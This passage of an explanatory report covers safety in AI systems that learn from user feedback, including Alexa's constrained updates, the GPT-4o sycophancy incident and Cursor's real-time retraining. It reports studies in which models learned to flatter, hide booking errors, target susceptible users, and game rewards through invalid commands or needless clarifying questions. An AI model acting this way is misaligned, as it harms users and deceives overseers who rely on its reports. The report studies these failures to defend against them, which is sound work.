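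This protection does not weaken as the reward grows or the weights drift, provided that learning can't alter the shield. An output filter can serve as a shield if it applies an exact rule, but a classifier only estimates whether a text is harmful. The confirmation rule needs only a record that the software can check and a reliable way to recognise claims of success. Requiring the assistant to announce bookings through a fixed form would make those claims easier to recognise.

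Many harms have no such record. A developer can't write an exact rule against flattering a lonely user or playing down the risks of gambling. A shield can also make the learning worse. If the user gives the shield's replacement reply a thumbs-up and the system credits that rating to the model's original draft, training makes the forbidden draft more likely. The shield then has to intervene more often, and the learned habit appears in full if somebody later removes the shield. The developer should credit the rating to the reply the user saw, and may also want to give forbidden drafts a negative reward.

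### Amazon's limits for Alexa

Amazon tested limits on how much a model's behaviour could change in a large commercial system, its voice assistant Alexa. Alexa has to decide which of thousands of "skills", such as a music service, should handle a request. A model with about 12 million weights made this choice and learned from measures of customer satisfaction. A sudden change in its behaviour could annoy customers and, in shopping, reduce Amazon's revenue.

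Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, measured how closely a new version replicates the one in use:

replication = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences in probability)

If the old version sends a request to one skill 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and the new version does so 70% and 30% of the time, the differences add up to 0.4 and replication is 80%. Staff could then set a permitted range for each domain, meaning each type of request. The most detailed set of limits was:

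| Domain | Permitted replication |
|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% |
| Music | 90–97% |
| Knowledge questions | 80–95% |
| All others | 98–100% |

The upper limit for music made the system try alternatives there, while shopping stayed almost unchanged.

Training added a penalty whenever replication fell outside its range, with a separate weight for each domain. The simplest version used one fixed weight. An older method, minimax, kept raising the weights as long as any violation remained. Kachuee and Lee's method instead made a trial update to a copy of the model, checked on a second batch of data how well the copy stayed within the limits, and changed the weights in the direction that would have reduced the violations. It then carried out the real update. The weights could therefore rise when the model broke a limit and fall again afterwards. The check gave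 every domain equal importance, so that violations in a small domain would not be obscured by results from a busy one.

The researchers used about 40 million logged decisions from 27 domains, with 85% for training, 10% for validation and 5% for testing. They compared their method with training without constraints and with the two simpler penalties. These are the results for the limits in the table above:

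| Method | Estimated reward | Fewer violations, averaged over domains | Fewer violations, over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.45% | baseline | baseline |
| Fixed penalty weight | 88.36% | 28% | 65% |
| Minimax | 88.11% | 62% | 82% |
| Weights adjusted by trial | 88.41% | 78% | 90% |

The new method prevented the most violations and earned about one percentage point less reward than training without constraints. Staff expressed the constraints as limits, but some violations remained, so the constraints worked as strong penalties rather than interlocks.

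Amazon also tested the method live in two trials, each lasting a week and covering about 6 million customers, half of them on the ordinary system. The new method replicated the ordinary system's decisions 99.11% of the time and raised the reward by 0.19%, a statistically significant gain. An earlier safeguard, which mixed the learning model with one that copied the old behaviour, replicated 98.13% of decisions and did not improve the reward. However, the live trial of the new method set the same 99% minimum for every domain. Amazon used only logged data to test stricter limits for shopping than for music.

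This is good evidence that a developer can keep updates stable at scale while still improving a system. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a replication rate doesn't measure whether the 1% that changed was harmful. The limit also applies to each update separately, so if every update moved Alexa's behaviour by one percentage point in the same direction, 100 updates could in theory replace it completely.

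The choice of measure matters here too. Replication is based on total variation distance, and Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability. A flawed reward can therefore make bad actions more likely even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A 99% minimum lets an action that the old version never took rise to 1% in a single update, which any finite KL limit would forbid. This risk was modest for Alexa, which chose only among existing skills, but it would be greater for a chatbot that can write anything.

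Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that people have to define the domains and their limits, which can be difficult. The constrained methods also had a two- to threefold computing overhead.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users' approval is the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these, then repeated the process with the updated model.

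Some 130,000 different opening situations covered four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
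| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the model almost always behaved properly, except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist considered selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern. A different training method also produced it, though less reliably.

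Most of the experiments by Hillel and colleagues used KTO, a training method with a setting that plays much the same role as *b*. This already limited how far the model could move to some extent, but it did not prevent the harmful behaviour. The setting was 0.1 in most runs, though the rewards were on a different scale from those in the worked example.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. Notes about each user hinted at which kind they were, for example by describing someone as easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm among them and behaved properly with the rest. This combination earns the most reward because both groups approve of the responses they get.

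Removing the hints about gullibility did not solve the problem. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, the model learned to tell them apart by an arbitrary clue, such as a preference for red over blue. When the opening messages were identical, it had to distinguish the users during the conversation and often misidentified them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with non-susceptible users.

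Targeting also makes a limit on average distance less useful. Suppose the model always gives susceptible users an answer that the reference model gives one time in a thousand. The distance is 6.9 nats in each of those conversations, but if they make up 2% of the total and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.14 nats. A separate limit for each group of users, like Amazon's limits for each domain, would catch more, but only if the developer knew which groups to look at.

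### Why both remedies sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to every round of training, using public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. The models did score better on standard tests for toxicity and flattery, so a developer relying on those tests could have released a model that was still harmful in the therapy setting.

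This is probably because the safety data and the user ratings covered different situations. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general and still learn to encourage a gambler described in its notes as easily convinced. For much the same reason, clean data did little to prevent Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of written principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5, with conversations scoring above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and the benefits did not reliably add up when versions were combined.

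In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference.

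The judge had removed one way to earn a high rating but had not made the honest reply any more rewarding. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so training favoured whatever pleased them and the judge did not catch. A shield that reports every failed booking would stop the system from lying about the failure or hiding it, but not from discouraging the user before the booking. To prevent that, the developer would have to change the reward, for instance by asking users for their rating only after they have learned whether the booking exists.

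Cheruvu and colleagues had much more success replacing toxic replies and training the chatbot to prefer harmless ones. Their attackers supplied bad examples, but the chatbot was not continually rewarded for new forms of toxicity after each repair. Repeated training on approval does reward them, which makes it a harder test of a filter.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence that its reply is safe, or that the model intends to manipulate anyone, because the reasoning can differ from whatever produced the answer. When the researchers asked their trained models to reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

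### How realistic is the simulated feedback?

The settings are artificial in several ways. A real booking tool does not fail every time, and Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for rewards in the advice setting to come from users' good experiences after harmful actions. The language model that played the users also rated every conversation, whereas real users rarely give ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that these details matter less if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, because the model can learn to target that minority. Their experiments support this for minorities as small as 2% of users, but don't show how quickly the model would learn to do it from rare and inconsistent ratings.

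They did not test real users, partly because deliberately exposing people to such a model could be unethical. No one appears to have directly replicated the work with real users since, but two later studies examine parts of the question with real feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety and a KL penalty. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

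| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions come from a live trial in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% gain is solid, but the smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye had become a way to earn reward.

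A KL penalty gives little protection against a habit like this. If we count only whether a reply contains "bye", the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% is a KL divergence of less than 0.02 nats. The Love predictor also tended to score proper refusals poorly, because users seldom reward them. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward.

Han and colleagues show that training on real users' reactions can lead to reward hacking even with a penalty and a safety reward in place. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's coding model also had reward problems. But the "bye" habit in Han and colleagues' study is mostly a nuisance, and the study did not test whether the model manipulated susceptible people. The study also describes one round of training before the live trial, whereas the simulated model learned from its own latest conversations over many rounds. The largest gains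 in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where manipulation would matter most.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. The study examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automatic classifier assessed them for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

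The pattern changed when users noticed the harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that went against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. Developers can't learn from a rating about a harm that the user hasn't recognised. Asking for ratings later would help detect advice that users come to regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

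In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once, well below the 2% of users who were gullible in the simulation. The two figures measure different things, since people in crisis may still give sensible ratings and gullible people may not be in crisis. The classifiers also made mistakes, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better reply.

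Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people prefer and provides the reward in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the model to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. Picking from larger samples did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Such a reward therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it does not discourage disempowering replies.

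### Better rewards and newer remedies

Meta's results suggest changing how a system combines its rewards. In a weighted sum, a high enough Love reward can make up for a less helpful reply. Han and colleagues propose counting Love only when a reply scores high on helpfulness. A reply with a needless goodbye should score too low to qualify. They left this for future work, and the condition would not work if the helpfulness score also favoured manipulative replies. Sharma and colleagues suggest rewards based on how users fare over a longer period, which would address the gap between immediate approval and later regret but would take much longer to collect.

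Another approach is to train on feedback that may be flawed, but try to stop the model from carrying the resulting habits into ordinary use. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt explicitly justifies the unwanted behaviour. The model then associates the behaviour with that prompt, which the developer leaves out after release. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead attaches labels describing how replies were evaluated, so that the model can learn how behaviour should differ between weak and strong oversight. Its two experiments are deliberately small and provide only initial evidence. To use either method in a system that learns from users, the developer has to anticipate which flaws the feedback contains.

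Developers can also intervene in the model's internal activity while it works. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identifies patterns of activity associated with reward hacking and adjusts them only when needed, which disturbs the model less than constant adjustment would. The paper reports a significant reduction in reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability. Patterns found in programming tasks also worked in other areas, which is encouraging. But the method still needs testing on manipulation learned from users' ratings, because a chatbot that subtly discourages someone is harder to identify than a program that cheats on a coding test.

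The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most proposed methods for training against manipulation in general have mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations, and that rewarding true statements can favour deception that is harder to detect. Training a model to protect users' well-being also requires deciding what to do when what people want now differs from what they say they want on reflection.

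Testing whether these remedies work requires measuring a model's effects on people as well as its replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. A developer could run such an experiment before and after training on user feedback, but would need enough susceptible participants to detect a model that manipulates only them. If 2% of users were susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them.

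## Testing and human review before an update is released

A release gate is the set of tests and approvals between training and release. Measuring how a model affects people protects users only if a bad result stops the release, so the gate is an interlock only if staff cannot release an update that fails. It helps to write down the pass mark before testing, because people who have spent months on an update can usually find a reason to accept a result slightly below it.

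Many developers finish their testing with an A/B test, in which they give the candidate update to a small share of users and compare those users' reactions with everyone else's. The test is also partly a release, because the update can already harm the people who try it. Developers learn of the harm only if they measure something that reveals it.

### Labelling, approving and watching

Companies often say that humans review their systems, which can mean that people label data, approve an update or watch a live system.

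A labeller judges one example at a time, deciding, for instance, whether a reply is abusive. The labels go into the training data or the answer key for a test. A single mistake matters little, and labellers usually have no say in whether an update is released. Scatter Lab planned to have three people check Luda's data for discrimination, and they would have been labellers.

An approver decides whether to release a candidate as a whole, based on the test results and on talking to it. A wrong decision affects every user at once. After release, a watcher monitors the system through samples of its replies, complaints and statistics. By the time the watcher notices a fault, some users have already encountered it.

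Doing one review job well does not make up for doing another poorly. Labellers who see only single replies can't tell that a model has started to agree with everyone, because agreeing is often the right answer. An approver who tests a candidate update for a day won't see how it affects a user over three months.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of pre-release checks is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

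OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and fresher data were used. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

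Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the reward favours a frank reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, and training then makes flattering replies more common.

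OpenAI did test the combined model as well. These were the main checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of messages | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Experts talking to the model | Whether it felt helpful and respectful | Some said it felt slightly off |
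| A/B test | Ratings, choices between two replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts those rules and OpenAI's promises of rigorous measurement with what the company did, and concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That conclusion seems fair, because OpenAI could not have used its rule against sycophancy to block an update without a test for breaches of it.

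The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test. The same problem arises whenever a developer uses the reward signal, or something close to it, to decide whether to release an update. The test then checks whether training worked, but can't show whether the reward was a good one. At least one important measure in the release decision has to come from another source, such as trained readers who do not know which version they are reading.

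Before OpenAI released the update, several of its expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The numbers were good, however, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Nothing in the release process required anyone to stop the launch when testers raised concerns.

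OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use for two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Monitoring caught the problem with OpenAI's update fairly quickly, but by then all users had had the update for two days. Changing the system prompt is the fastest remedy, though OpenAI later wrote that this affects a model's replies less than further training does. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its two accounts how many people received harmful advice or acted on it.

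### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more users try updates before release. In a longer account a few days later, it promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an optional "alpha" phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of every update, however small.

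There is good evidence that OpenAI introduced the tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports scores on fixed messages that could provoke a sycophantic reply, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

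These gains may be somewhat smaller than they look. OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If the same automatic grader produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader flags as flattery. Still, training against sycophancy goes further than rewriting the prompt, and experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) had warned that small targeted fixes would not be enough.

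OpenAI also extended its tests to related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an update released on 3 October 2025, describes new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reports that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent than in the version of 15 August, which users had already had for weeks.

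The promise to block launches is harder to verify. The system card presents the sycophancy results as improvements but doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release. It also describes a release that went ahead despite worse test results. GPT-5's fast model handled requests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative material significantly worse than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual material and judged that it broke the rules only mildly. On hate speech, the company noted that another of its models scored about the same. The company released the model and promised improvements.

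This decision may well have been reasonable, since the new model was significantly better at handling requests about illegal activities, and a rule that rejected every candidate with one worse score would reject nearly all of them. But it means that OpenAI uses some of its safety tests to inform a judgement rather than to enforce a limit. A developer can do both by setting a minimum safety score for each kind of harm, which no approver may waive, and using judgement for models that meet every minimum.

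Tests also become less informative over time. OpenAI wrote that its recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, so the test no longer shows whether an update is slightly safer or less safe. OpenAI replaced it with harder multi-turn conversations. A learning system needs such replacements regularly, because a test that developers repeatedly use to choose between candidate updates gradually becomes something like a reward signal.

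GPT-5 uses a router to decide which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when people switch models and which responses they prefer. If users prefer the answers of the more flattering model, the router could learn to send more conversations to it, making the whole system more sycophantic even though neither model had changed. Pre-release checks that cover only new models would miss this, just as they would have missed xAI's change to Grok's instructions.

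### Retraining every five hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor can update its coding model, Composer, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' work with the current checkpoint and turns the programmers' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

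Cursor has a technical reason to release updates quickly, because slow human review would make its training worse as well as delay it. Its training method works best when the data comes from the version of the model being updated. If reviewers held a checkpoint for a week, the old version would keep producing data, but the developer could not use the new version's mistakes to train the next one. Training on the old version's data instead would give less reliable results and make the model more likely to exaggerate a habit until it no longer helps anyone.

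In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and responses came 10.3% sooner. Small gains like these are plausible for frequent updates, but Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure was not counted. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid commands as examples of what not to do. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how anyone noticed the problem.

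This exploit reveals a risk in training filters that the experiments with trolls could not. A model that learns from rewards does better when a bad example is removed than when it is penalized, so removal is less cautious than it seems. Similarly, if a developer discards every conversation in which a user gets angry, a chatbot could learn that making people angry carries no penalty, or even that it helps avoid a thumbs-down.

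In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from how good its edits were, and it could not lose marks for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a bad choice. The rate at which Composer edited code fell sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

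The mathematics of an older Cursor model helps to explain why. Tab suggests the next bit of code as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

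0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when *p* is below 25%. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions interrupt people. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Composer could also ask a question to score zero instead of risking a negative score on an edit. Doing less was an improvement in the other product but a fault in Composer. A test of only the quality of finished edits would have passed both, because a model that attempts only easy edits makes good ones. To catch the fault, someone had to track how often the model made edits and know that this rate should not fall.

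The gate probably did not catch the second exploit, because Cursor credits monitoring with finding it. Some checkpoints that had learned the exploit had probably reached users by then, though the company does not say how many. The harm seems to have been limited to annoyance. Jackson and colleagues argue that models cheat more often when they learn from live use, but that the cheating is harder to hide because real users trying to get something done complain about it, whereas a simulated test records a higher score.

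That is convincing for programmers, who can see that the code they asked for is missing, but much less so for conversation. People whom a chatbot has flattered or misled often approve of its responses, as Claude's users did when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Cursor's fast cycle is evidence that frequent automated releases can work when users recognise the faults that matter, but it provides little evidence about faults they don't recognise. The evidence also comes from Cursor itself, which chose the two failures it described. Its account includes no published examination of its gate by an outside group.

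OpenAI's staff needed about two days to recognise a fault that many users found obvious. In that time, a system updated as often as Cursor's can go through nine more updates, each trained on conversations with the faulty version before it.

### How many conversations must people read?

An approver usually cannot read more than a few hundred conversations before a release. Suppose an update harms 2% of users, and harms them in 10% of their conversations. If everyone uses the system equally often, the share of harmful conversations is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500. The chance that 200 randomly chosen conversations include at least one of these is

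1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Two times out of three, the reviewers see nothing wrong. With 500 million users, the 2% would be 10 million people.

Reviewers would need to read about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case. One case may not be enough, since an approver may put a single bad reply down to chance. If it takes three to persuade the team, a sample of 200 conversations has less than a 1% chance of containing that many. If reviewers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 200, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of conversations are harmful. That upper limit is more than seven times the rate in this example.

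Testers need a large number of conversations to tell whether an update is more harmful than the version before it. If harmful conversations rise from one in 1,000 to one in 500, a standard calculation shows that testers need about 23,500 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for a team to read for each release.

Automatic graders can reduce the number of conversations that people need to review. Suppose a grader examines 100,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 180 harmful conversations and 998 harmless ones. Only 15% of the flagged conversations are harmful, but people have to read 1,178 conversations instead of 100,000. At two minutes each, this takes 39 hours, about a week's work for one person. If the review had to be repeated every five hours, it would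 occupy eight people continuously.

The grader can only flag the kinds of harm it recognises, though. In April 2025 OpenAI had no sycophancy test, and an automatic search for abuse would not have flagged a polite, enthusiastic reply to a terrible idea. Reading some conversations at random is a poor way to find rare harm, but it is still useful because it can reveal common faults that nobody thought to look for.

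Another way around the problem is to concentrate testing where harm is likely. If the team can write realistic test conversations that resemble those of the vulnerable 2%, one in ten should go wrong, and 29 conversations are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The choice of test conversations therefore often matters more than their number. Choosing them is difficult, because the developer has to know in advance who is vulnerable. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated approval, it distinguished susceptible users by clues as arbitrary as their favourite colour.

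OpenAI says that emotional dependency and mental distress are hard to measure, partly because they matter greatly but seem to occur rarely. The company asked clinicians to help define the conversations it should look for. This is a sensible use of expert time because the clinicians do not have to read thousands of ordinary chats to find the few worrying ones.

### How reliable are the people?

Reviewers don't recognise every harmful conversation they read, although the arithmetic so far assumes that they do. When OpenAI checked an automatic grader that looks for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. The company inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

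The figure gives a rough idea of human accuracy if we assume that every claim is either right or wrong and that people's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. If people and the grader were equally accurate, each would have to be correct about 85% of the time to agree on 75% of claims. If the grader were perfect, people would be correct on 75%. The grader did better than people, so on these assumptions human accuracy was between 75% and about 85%. It could be higher or lower for other tasks, and OpenAI did the inspection itself. Even so, it makes little sense to measure everything else against human verdicts as if they were always correct.

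If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful conversations, the chance of finding a case among the 200 in the example falls from 33% to 27%. These random misses lower the chance less than the small sample does. Mistakes that all reviewers share are worse, because adding reviewers doesn't correct them. For example, every reviewer may enjoy a warm, flattering reply and so fail to recognise it as harmful.

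People also tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, an effect called automation bias. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) cites research showing that clinicians frequently follow a system's scores, alerts and recommendations even when the decision is formally theirs. The paper is a legal analysis and reports no measurements of its own. A doctor reading a scan is also in a different position from an engineer approving a chatbot, but the same bias could weaken human review of an update. Approvers normally see the test results first, and a long list of passed tests makes it harder to insist that something feels wrong.

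Suppose that an approver relying only on their own judgment would reject 60% of the bad candidates that the tests miss. If the approver defers to the passed tests half the time, that falls to 30%. Every update would still have a human decision on record, so nobody outside would see the difference. As a simple precaution, approvers could use the candidate and write down their verdict before they see any scores. The developer could also include known bad checkpoints, such as a release it has withdrawn, among the candidates without telling the approvers, and count how many they reject. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o failure include no such figure, so readers can tell that its testers noticed something once, but not how often they would.

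A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. If each misses 20% of bad candidates and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both. If the second reviewer copies the first one's decision half the time, that rises to 12%. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, the EU's AI Act forbids acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

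### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The AI Act applies its strictest design rules to high-risk systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, and AI that makes or supports important decisions about people in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. A general chatbot doesn't normally belong to either group, so these rules would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update even if they had been in force.

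*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that Article 15(4) of the Act covers high-risk systems that learn online. Their developers must "eliminate or reduce" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable steps against such feedback loops. For example, a hiring system might learn from the careers of the people it recommended. It gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done, so an early bias can reinforce itself.

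The provision does not specify a test or a permitted amount of drift. Nolte and colleagues contrast online learning with training on a fixed set of data all at once, but a model that its developer retrains every month on users' ratings does not clearly fit either category. They point out that the distinction may matter less than it seems, because Article 15(1) requires every high-risk system to stay accurate and robust throughout its life. Feedback loops can also damage a system that never updates, by changing the people or situations it deals with.

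The Act also treats honest drift and deliberate poisoning differently. As Nolte and colleagues read it, robustness concerns unintended faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, with data poisoning named as one. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because developers have more control over faults within their own systems than over what attackers do. On this reading, the stricter duty applies when ordinary users' honest ratings slowly change a company's system, which is the kind of steering that filters are worst at catching.

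The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which seems optimistic, since knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it.

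The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concern monitoring a system in use. They do not require a person to approve each update, and a button that stops a system's actions does not necessarily stop its learning. The Act's closest equivalent to a required check before release is the conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the law. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, except for changes that the developer defined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

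Khan and Saeed point out that it is unclear how precisely the developer must define them. Until official standards settle the matter, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters the medical performance recorded in the system's documents. That rule would be demanding for a system that learns, because retraining is usually meant to improve its performance.

None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026.

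### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device developers obtain approval for future updates. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time.

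*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan for updating Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The plan listed the permitted kinds of change and set out how to train and test them. The developer had to keep each patient's data in only one of the sets used for training, tuning and final testing. The updated software had to reach the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, and do no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients.

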